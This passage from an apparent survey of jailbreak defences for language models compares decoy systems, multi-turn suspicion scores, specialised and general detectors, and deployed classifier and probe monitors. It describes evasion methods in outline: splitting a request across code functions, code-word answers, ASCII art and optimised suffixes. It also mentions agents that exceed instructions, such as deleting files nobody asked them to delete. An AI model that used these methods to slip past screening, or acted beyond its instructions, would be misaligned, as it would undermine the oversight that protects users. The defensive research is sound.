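| 4 | Disguises the scene better | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a defender that judged only the fourth message would let it through, but the history keeps the score above the threshold. The history can also count against an honest user. If the deferring agent wrongly rates the user's first message at 2.0 and then rates the next two at −0.5, the second still scores 0.62, and the score drops below the threshold only at the third.

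A running total of message scores helps only if some of the attacker's messages would pass on their own. *HRGuard* (2026), which covers a related kind of manipulation in conversations between AI agents, compared a threshold on single messages with a threshold on a running total. The two gave almost identical results because the attackers' individual messages already scored well above the threshold.

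The total does not help against gradual escalation either if the agent rates each message separately. Four harmless-looking messages rated −0.5 each would lower the suspicion score from 0.38 to 0.28. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis that reaches a similar conclusion about averaging the risk of individual turns.

### What CoopGuard's tests measured

To test CoopGuard, Li and colleagues built a dataset called EMRA from 100 harmful requests. Each request appears once in plain form, once as rephrased by GPT-4, and in 50 jailbreak templates of eight types, for a total of 5,200 prompts. The table gives the attack success rates for the multi-turn test, in percent.

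| Primary model | CoopGuard | Best compared defence | Average of the five compared defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 12.6 |

The abstract reports an average reduction of 69%, which matches the drop from the compared defences' average of 10.3% to CoopGuard's 3.2%. The best compared defence for each model averages 4.2%, and CoopGuard's reduction relative to that is 23%. The results include no undefended model, so they do not show how many attacks the primary models would have refused on their own.

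The best defences compared with CoopGuard were simple. GoalPriority, the best with GPT-5 and Gemini, instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness. Self-Reminder, the best with DeepSeek, reminds it to behave responsibly. CoopGuard used GPT-5 agents to help all three models, so some of its advantage with DeepSeek may come from GPT-5's judgement rather than the division of roles. The comparison includes no other team of agents and no single GPT-5 judge with access to the same history.

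The multi-turn rates also appear to understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In 16 of the 18 results, the multi-turn rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the simple average of the rates for plain, rephrased and jailbreak prompts. But an attacker who sends all three kinds needs only one of them to work. With DeepSeek-V3, CoopGuard let through 13.8% of the rephrased questions, compared with 7.9% for Self-Reminder. An attacker who included a rephrased question would therefore succeed against CoopGuard at least 13.8% of the time if that rate held within a conversation.

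EMRA's prompts are also fixed in advance, although Li and colleagues describe an attacker who studies each reply before writing the next message. A scripted attacker cannot learn from a refusal or be misled by a decoy. The best evidence that keeping a record helps comes from a test with conversations of 5 to 20 turns. The success rate of attacks on CoopGuard stayed below 2% throughout, while the rates for at least two defences without a memory rose towards the twentieth turn.

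### What a decoy gains

Li and colleagues also report a deception rate, the share of conversations in which a model judge scored a reply as successful misdirection. It averaged 34% for CoopGuard and never exceeded 7% for the other defences. Decoys and refusals both withhold the harmful content, so a defender that refused every attack would be safe despite a deception rate of zero. The judge also assesses whether a reply looks misleading, which does not show that it misled anyone.

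The other measure is the number of tokens an attacker uses per conversation, which was about three times as high with CoopGuard as with the other defences. The prompts are the same for every defence, so the increase presumably comes from longer replies that the attacker has to process. This makes persistence more expensive, but a well-funded attacker can still succeed, and the operator also has to pay to generate the decoys.

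Both measures would matter more if decoys made real attackers give up. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tested whether decoys have this effect on automated attackers that adjust to each reply. Their system, ProAct, acts only when the primary model refuses.

1. A monitor detects the refusal and summarises the request.
2. A defender agent writes a decoy from the summary, such as a string of Base64 that looks like hidden instructions but decodes to something harmless.
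3. An evaluator judges whether the decoy looks like a successful jailbreak. If it does not, the defender agent revises it.
4. The attacker's own judge takes the decoy for a success, and the attack stops.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the primary model, ProAct's decoys reduced PAIR's success rate from 57% to 3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They were less effective against X-Teaming, in which several attacking agents plan a conversation and revise it as they go, reducing its success rate from 100% to 52%. This is probably because a well-planned conversation gets fewer refusals, and ProAct can replace only refusals.

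Decoys worked better when a separate defender increased the number of refusals. The X-Teaming attack succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests across four test sets when AutoDefense screened the replies, and on at most 2% when Zhao and colleagues also added decoys.

These results depend on the attacker stopping at the first apparent success. A person can check whether the instructions work, or ask again in a new conversation and compare the answers. An automated attacker could do this too, with some extra work.

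### When an honest user receives the decoy

An honest user who gets a refusal knows that the system will not help, so they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a decoy gives them no such signal. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller would be dangerous for a small child, and the defender mistakes this for planning a poisoning. A refusal would be unhelpful, but a vague, confident decoy could endanger the child.

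Zhao and colleagues limit decoys to requests that the primary model has refused, because decoys in every reply would confuse well-meaning users. But models also refuse harmless requests, and ProAct then gives an honest user a decoy instead of a refusal.

CoopGuard can mislead users whom the primary model would have helped. On an equal mix of attacks and harmless messages, it flagged 98% of the attacks and 9% of the harmless messages. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so at those rates most flagged messages would be harmless. CoopGuard refuses high-risk messages but uses decoys to delay or misdirect the senders of merely suspicious ones, and false alarms are most likely among these.

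Li and colleagues also measured the quality of replies in ordinary conversations. With CoopGuard, the average rating fell from 8.43 to 7.82 for GPT-5, from 8.33 to 7.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 9.31 to 7.71 for DeepSeek-V3. They call the loss marginal, but that is hard to accept for DeepSeek-V3. The averages also don't show what happened to the users who were misled, because a few very bad replies may barely change an average.

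Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, propose a decoy that changes a reply's wording but not its meaning. Many automated attacks use a judge model to score each reply for harmfulness and keep revising a message until its reply beats the best score so far. D-Judge rewords replies to change those scores. Suppose the replies to three messages would have scored 2, 3 and 4. If rewording raises the first score to 4, the next two replies no longer look like progress, and the attacker revises messages that were working. A separate check rejects any rewrite that changes the meaning.

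The method rewrites replies without changing their meaning, so an honest user gets the same information in slightly different words. Gong and colleagues report lower success rates for all seven attacks they tested on GPT-4o, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. But a harmful reply stays harmful after the rewrite. The method also assumes that the attacker relies on an automated judge, so it should do little against a person who reads the replies.

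### HoneyTrap and gradual escalation

CoopGuard's design excludes gradual escalation, but *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had already tested a very similar system on it. The two papers share six researchers and report identical delay and throughput, and the four agents in each system have almost the same roles under different names. HoneyTrap uses different test data, with 100 attacks that escalate over 3 to 10 turns and 100 harmless conversations of the same length.

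In one attack, the user first asks whether politicians should be accountable, then whether someone should investigate substance abuse among leaders, and eventually wants a defamatory article about a president. HoneyTrap's estimate that the user was malicious rose from 0.09 to 0.34 and then 0.55 over the first three messages. A score that takes earlier messages into account can therefore rise even when each message is mild.

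| Primary model | HoneyTrap | Best compared defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.4% | 26.4% |

These attack success rates are well below those of the compared defences, but they depend on the judge. Li and colleagues checked their results with human annotators and a second model judge. By the human labels, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against both HoneyTrap and GoalPriority, and 5% against Self-Reminder. By the second model's labels, on a sample of 100 conversations, the rate was 7% for HoneyTrap and 2% for Self-Reminder. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim that HoneyTrap had the lowest rate under every judge. The other judges' labels do support the claim that it produced more decoys.

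HoneyTrap's main measure of deception is even less informative about safety than CoopGuard's. It counts a conversation as misled if at least one reply is a decoy, so a conversation in which another reply contains the harmful content can count as both a successful deception and a successful attack. The paper also claims that the defence does not reduce the quality of ordinary conversations, but it gives ratings only for the defended models.

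### Judging the whole conversation

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, tested a defence on attackers that respond to what the defender does. THRD uses no decoys. One module rates the current message from 1 to 5, another reads the whole conversation and judges whether it is heading towards harm, and a third judges whether the model's last reply could help an attacker. A fixed formula combines them:

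F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H,

where R is the rating of the current message and H is the weight of the warnings from the previous turn. If neither of the other modules gave a warning, H is zero. The formula gives history the most weight when the current message looks harmless. THRD also adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns.

Suppose the reader's tenth question about alibis is rated 2. With a clean history, F is 2 and the model answers normally. If earlier warnings have raised H to, say, 2.4, F is 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8. This is above THRD's threshold of 3.5, so the system refuses the question and every later message in the conversation.

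The following table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent. The Tempest attack explores several possible continuations of a conversation at once. Ma and colleagues ran ProAct separately on each turn to represent defences without memory.

| Primary model | Attack | No defence | ProAct on each turn | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 100 | 63.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tempest | 84.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
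| Llama-3-8B | X-Teaming | 86.7 | 47.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Tempest | 84.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

ProAct did almost as well as THRD against Tempest, so an attack that lasts many turns can still be detectable from individual turns. Judging the whole conversation showed an advantage against X-Teaming.

Ma and colleagues' ablation of THRD suggests that history matters. With Llama-3-8B, the module that rates single messages reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 86.7% to 33.3% on its own. The full system reduced it to 1.6%, and removing only the module that reads the conversation raised it again to 26.1%. The order of the messages mattered little, since shuffling the history in a test with Tempest raised the attack's success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues also point out that THRD first refused more than 70% of X-Teaming attacks at the second turn or later. This is less convincing,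 because a judge of single messages might also have refused at the second turn if that message was more explicit.

THRD judges each reply only after sending it, so the judgement can affect the next turn but cannot stop the current reply. Mia and colleagues note that a monitor can update its assessment with every message. This helps only if the warning comes before the last harmful step. Ma and colleagues tested conversations of at most seven turns, and they expect slower attacks to be harder to detect.

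False refusals on XSTest rose by 2.8 percentage points with both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%. But XSTest contains single questions, so it does not measure how often THRD wrongly refuses an honest user during a long conversation. Refusals are permanent, so if the chance of a wrong refusal were 2% at each turn, 18% of honest users would be locked out of their conversation within ten turns. They could start a new one, but so could an attacker, and THRD would then have no history to use. Ma and colleagues accept that permanent refusal may be too strict for a general-purpose service.

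A better test would include long, harmless conversations that resemble attacks, such as a novelist's questions about poisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes such training data for a single classifier that reads the whole conversation. About half of the 98,626 conversations are safe, including some deliberately difficult cases.

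## How well do specialised defenders cover new and combined attacks?

A defender built for one jailbreak family helps only if the jailbreak belongs to that family and the router sends it to that defender. Everything else goes to a fallback, such as a general guard. The system's overall miss rate M is a sum over the families f:

M = Σ t_f × [r_f × s_f + (1 − r_f) × g_f]

Here t_f is the share of attacks that use family f, r_f is the share of those that the router sends to the right specialist, s_f is the specialist's miss rate, and g_f is the fallback's miss rate. A new family has no specialist, so r_f is zero.

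Suppose 90% of attacks come from known families, the router is right 95% of the time, specialists miss 2% and the fallback misses 60%.

| Source of the miss | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The right specialist misses a known family | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.02 | 1.7 |
| The router sends a known family to the fallback, which misses it | 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.60 | 2.7 |
| The fallback misses a new family | 0.10 × 0.60 | 6.0 |
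| Total | | 10.4 |

Perfect specialists would only reduce the total to 8.7%. Halving the fallback's miss rate would reduce it to 6.1%.

The total also assumes a fixed mix of attacks, but attackers can choose their methods. If an attacker uses only new families of attack, the fallback misses 60% of the attempts.

The primary model may still refuse jailbreaks that the defenders miss, but which ones it refuses can depend partly on chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models, some of which differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of the pairs that differed only in this seed. A developer who replaces the primary model may therefore need specialists for different families of jailbreaks,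 although larger models might vary less.

### Where one family ends and another begins

The argument for specialists is that jailbreaks in a family share a structure even when their topic and wording change. *Rapid Response* supports this, finding that one example per method was enough to stop most altered wrappers.

Researchers disagree about how to divide jailbreaks into families. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) cites one classification with 10 patterns and another with 21 categories. Its own classification has 15 patterns, two of which ("superior model" and "simulate jailbreaking") have the same description. A router cannot reliably separate families with the same description. The choice of labels also determines whether an attack counts as a new family or a variant of an old one.

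Attackers can also combine attack families. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of systems that screen prompts and replies, used a tool with 148 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as an encoding or a fictional setting. These blocks can form 10,878 pairs, and the tool can combine more than two at once. The researchers tested 843 configurations. Building a specialist for every combination would be impractical, so a specialist for one family has to recognise that family inside a mixture.

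How well specialised defenders cover a combined attack depends on how its wrappers fit together. If a prompt shows features of two families, and each specialist independently catches 90% of attacks from its own family, the pair misses only 1% when either can block, so the combination helps the defence. But if an attacker writes the whole gossip scene in cipher, the gossip defender receives unreadable text and only the cipher defender can act. A router that assigns one label per message also loses the advantage of two specialists, unless it decodes the text and routes the result again.

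### Tests that hold out a whole family

Many detection rates come from tests on new prompts from attack families already in the detector's training data. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents, explains that a random split puts every kind of attack in both the training and the test data, so the result measures how well the detector fits that collection rather than how well it generalises. To measure generalisation, the researchers removed one family at a time from training and tested the detector on that family. They also held out harmless sessions from the same computers, so the test did not reuse familiar background data.

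Hawkins and colleagues ran both kinds of test with BERT, a small language model that they trained to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

| Test prompts | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| New prompts of known types | 1.7% |
| Held-out type: acting as a superior model | 0% |
| Held-out type: "sudo mode", a pretended administrator mode | 0% |
| Held-out type: simulated jailbreaking | 4% |
| Held-out type: character role play | 4% |
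| Held-out type: ethical appeal | 8% |

Hawkins and colleagues point out that the superior-model, sudo-mode and simulated-jailbreaking types are closely related, so the training data always contained attacks similar to the held-out type. Ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, were the most distinct type, and the classifier missed them most often.

These miss rates are low, but the test was fairly easy. Other classifiers assigned most of the type labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some prompts of the held-out type probably remained in the training data. Prompts of different types also share vocabulary. Many mention ChatGPT, and jailbreaks are more likely than ordinary prompts to mention OpenAI, so a classifier could recognise a new type by its vocabulary rather than its method. The study excluded other languages and random-looking strings, which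 would have differed more from the training data.

The results were much worse in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which covers optimised prompts that read like normal text. The researchers set each detector's threshold using all but one attack family and tested it on the family they left out. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If both shares are half, F1 is 0.5. At the standard setting, their own detector averaged 0.45 to 0.49, and a windowed perplexity filter averaged 0.47 to 0.51. The filter's scores are inflated because the researchers chose its best window size separately for each held-out family.

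By contrast, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families, with no false alarms. These attacks are all meant to make a model reveal its system prompt. That shared goal may help a detector recognise attacks that use new methods, whereas jailbreaks can be used to get anything a model would otherwise refuse.

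Some researchers hold out whole datasets instead of attack families, which is easier because it does not require family labels. But two datasets can contain the same kind of attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 18 datasets and merges two of them because both come from password-extraction games with identical system prompts. Held-out datasets can also differ from the training data in more than the jailbreak method. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains on four sources and tests on five others, including AdvBench and HarmBench, so the test partly measures whether a detector trained on jailbreaks also recognises harmful requests without a jailbreak wrapper.

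### A good average can hide a missed family

Another approach is to train a general detector without any jailbreaks, so that every attack family is new to it. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that accept images as well as text. Its detector had an average AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. It does not measure how many attacks the detector would catch at a threshold that keeps false alarms low.

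In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how well four detectors cover 12 jailbreak families. The detectors use the primary model's internal signals, and the tests ran on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, all several years old. One detector, MTK, comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). It compares a prompt's path through the model with those of known harmless and harmful prompts, and needs no jailbreak examples. These detectors show how a general method can cover families unevenly, although they are not separate agents.

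With a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, MTK caught 74% of jailbreaks on Llama-3, averaged over the jailbreak families. But it caught only 0.2% of those from SAA, a family that uses optimised suffixes. Its AUROC for SAA was still 0.918 because SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost all fell below the threshold. The suffix hid the harmful requests from MTK. When the researchers built 850 SAA prompts from different harmful requests, MTK caught 96.9% of them without the suffix and 0.7% with it.

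At a stricter target of 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average with any model. A windowed perplexity filter was worse on average, at 9% to 17%, but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. A specialist that takes little compute can therefore cover a family of attacks that more general detectors miss, even if it is nearly useless against most others.

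Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to improve MTK's detection of SAA by replacing 200 of its 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-like prompts and resetting the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught.

| Model | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA-like references | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, with SAA-like references |
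|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change closed the gap but weakened detection of the other families by six or seven points. On Mistral, it widened the gap and also weakened detection of the other families. Adding a separate SAA specialist avoids this side effect because it leaves the existing detector's scores unchanged, but the specialist adds false alarms of its own.

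### Do different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness?

If jailbreaks that look different work in similar ways inside the model, a defence against one might also help against others. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. These networks are parts of the primary model, not separate defenders.

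The researchers looked for components that were more active during successful jailbreaks than when the model refused the same requests without a wrapper. For each component, they calculated

Δ = P(active | successful jailbreak) − P(active | refused request)

and selected the components with the highest values. They did this for FlipAttack, DeepInception and Persuasion, which rewrites the request to be more persuasive. They then compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either.

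On OLMoE, a small open model, the sets of components selected for different attacks had a similarity of 0.31 to 0.38, where random sets would score about 0.07 and identical sets would score 1. For sets of equal size, this means that two attacks shared about half of their selected components, much more than chance would explain.

Liang and colleagues then trained the selected components to refuse one attack at a time. The table gives the percentage of replies that a model judge rated harmless.

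| Training | OLMoE: FlipAttack | OLMoE: DeepInception | OLMoE: Persuasion | Qwen3: FlipAttack | Qwen3: DeepInception | Qwen3: Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 10 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| FlipAttack | 100 | 18 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| DeepInception | 38 | 100 | 16 | 2 | 100 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 39 | 58 | 100 | 0 | 6 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Six of the 12 results for attacks not used in training improved and the other six got worse, although the paper describes "consistent improvements on unseen jailbreak methods". The largest gains included a rise from 10% to 58% on DeepInception after OLMoE was trained on Persuasion. In another test on OLMoE, with new harmful requests, five of six results improved. Training on one attack evidently gives some protection against others, but it is hard to predict which.

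The protection may also not come mainly from shared components. When the researchers trained randomly chosen components against FlipAttack, OLMoE's rate of harmless replies rose to 96% on DeepInception and 84% on Persuasion. The model then refused 34% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 12% after training the selected components. A model can therefore do better on new attacks because it has become more likely to refuse in general.

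All this concerns the model under attack. A separate defender analyses the text with its own network or word counts, so two jailbreaks that activate the same parts of the primary model may not be similar by the defender's measures. The overlap might carry over to a defender that is itself a large language model, but this is less likely for a word-counting classifier such as MoJE's.

### Specialised detectors and general models on the same tests

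Benchmarks that run several defenders on the same attacks show that their coverage is uneven. In their 2025 survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested nine attacks on Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model. The table gives the miss rates of four defenders that screen prompts. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that Meta built to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, while Llama Guard and GuardReasoner are general guards. TAP is an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, and DrAttack splits the request into harmless-looking parts.

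| Defender | Jailbreaks shared online | GCG suffixes | TAP | DrAttack | Requests in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 8% | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 56% | 39% | 46% | 84% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | 1% | 0% | 7% | 36% | 35% |

Prompt Guard caught every jailbreak that users had shared online but almost nothing from TAP or DrAttack. A developer who tested it only on shared jailbreaks would greatly overestimate its coverage. GuardReasoner, which reasons before it gives a verdict, caught more families of attack than Llama Guard but also blocked more acceptable prompts. The misses did not always matter, because Llama-3 refused most of the DrAttack and Bengali prompts on its own.

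*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised products with general models simply asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The researchers used 990 plain prompts and over 5,000 jailbreaks of three kinds: altered text such as Base64, fictional framings, and prompts from the automated attack PAIR. GPT-4 scored highest overall, with 0.926 out of 1. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and used GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt. The researchers concluded that detecting varied misuse requires the general abilities of large language models.

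That overall score includes plain harmful requests, which a jailbreak specialist may not be designed to catch. LLM Guard flagged about 80% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of plain harmful requests. (The paper's summary table appears to have these two columns swapped, based on its breakdown by type of harm.) On jailbreaks alone, LLM Guard did better than two of the general models, DeepSeek V3 (61%) and Mistral Large (64%), but worse than GPT-4 (87%). The specialised products' failures on unfamiliar formats such as Base64 are stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but the researchers tested few products, and the general models date from 2023 and 2024.

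BELLS-O, the successor to this benchmark, covers 33 systems, including newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its own jailbreak set applies 13 techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues also used three other datasets: the combined attacks described earlier and two public collections. General models had a higher median detection rate than the five specialised detectors on three of the four datasets.

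The difference in false alarms was larger. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught the most jailbreaks (95.3%) but flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors react to the wrapper, not to the harmful request inside it.

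A defender built to recognise wrappers is bound to do badly on this measure. The figures overstate how many requests the defender would wrongly block on a service whose honest users rarely use jailbreak wrappers, but they are more realistic for a service whose users write nested stories or share encoded text. The benchmark also leaves out multi-turn attacks and prompts optimised by automated search against a particular model.

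A stronger general model did not necessarily catch more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.2 (12.5%) but also caught fewer jailbreaks (86.4%). Both kinds of defender did poorly on ASCII art prompts, which draw the letters of a request using keyboard characters. The median specialised detector caught 43.1% of these prompts and the median general model 10.1%. The two detectors that caught them also flagged most harmless ASCII art, so they had presumably learned to detect the art without reading the request it spelled out.

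Specialised detectors did better on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will process. PIGuard caught 92.1% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the general models were prompted to look for harm, not injections, so a more suitable prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Specialists add less if a general model serves as the fallback. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the fallback misses 10% of attacks instead of 60%. Specialists then reduce the system's miss rate from 10% to 3.2%, a drop of about seven percentage points. With the weaker fallback, they reduced it from 60% to 10.4%, a drop of about 50 points. In either case, specialists add nothing against an attacker who uses only new attack families.

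## What do deployed systems use, and what does screening cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI both protect their models with separate defenders, and divide the screening mainly by harmful subject, such as biological weapons or hacking, rather than by jailbreak family. To limit compute, both run a lightweight check on every conversation and a more compute-intensive check only on suspicious ones.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

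The first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier on the prompt and another on the reply. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. A constitution for the detective novel would forbid naming the murderer and permit discussing the setting. The researchers also used many harmless prompts and replies to keep false refusals down. To cover a new threat, a developer can revise the list and generate more examples.

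The reply classifier checks the primary model's answer as it is being written, so it can stop a harmful answer partway. It helps against many-shot jailbreaks and optimised suffixes without having to recognise either, because the harmful answer is much the same whichever attack produced it. The prompt classifier can catch attempts to evade the reply classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked this design again and found two weaknesses. An attacker could get a question past the prompt classifier by scattering it across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to put the pieces together. An attacker could also tell the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Similarly, a reader of the detective novel might ask the model to name each suspect after a flower, and a classifier that has not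 received the prompt could not tell that "the tulip did it" identifies the culprit.

Such disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, which is a bad sign for defenders.

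Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply against it as the model writes. To compare the designs, they had red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for one method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

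The red-teamers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against the older pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. With such small counts, the drop could be due to chance. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four methods on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. But the effort involved also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to get past. Four methods got answers to all eight questions with the older pair, after an average of 27 hours' work by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one did with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

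### A cheap check before a costly one

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller classifier in front of a large one, at about a third of its cost. The small classifier reads everything and passes on about 10% of traffic. Only the large classifier can cause a refusal, so the small one can raise many false alarms without any user noticing. If the large classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

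1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units,

and more than three-quarters of that pays for the small classifier.

This arrangement used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. An updated large classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so the staging contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

Since most of the remaining cost was in the first check, the researchers next replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe reuses the activations, the numbers that the primary model computes anyway as it writes. At each token it calculates

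p = σ(W · ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, training sets W and b, and p is the probability that the exchange is harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion. Unlike a separate defender agent, however, a probe needs access to the inside of the primary model.

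Training the probe was awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could rate the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to stop a single odd word from raising an alarm. Attacks succeeded more often when either the weighting or the averaging was left out.

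The final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange while the primary model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores as z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).
4. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses.

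Combining the scores helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers, one large and one small, agreed more, and combining them helped less.

| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair (prompt and reply) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
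| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. If the Haiku classifier again uses one unit of compute and the probe almost none, average use is 0.055 units, about an eighth of the 0.43 units for the two classifiers. The researchers also report an eightfold reduction.

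Most of the drop in refusals came before any of the new designs. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, when screening also added 23% to the cost of running the model. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-classifier version. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so researchers may be wrongly refused more often than other users.

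In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no one found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single method that gets it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. No one in the paid programme found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

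### Monitors in newer products

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether each conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained for the task, classifies the reply against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high.

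In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers, which read the primary model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. When one is triggered, the reply pauses on the user's screen while another check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is harmless, the reply continues.

The companies' first checks look for different things. OpenAI's looks for a topic, so it should pass a student's ordinary question about viruses on to the safety reasoner. Cunningham and colleagues designed theirs to look for jailbreak attempts from the start. OpenAI's approach probably sends more harmless messages to the expensive check, but an attacker would have to hide the whole topic to avoid that check.

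Astra also has a separate misalignment monitor. It looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions when working as an agent, for instance by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring but gives no figure. The monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying it, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

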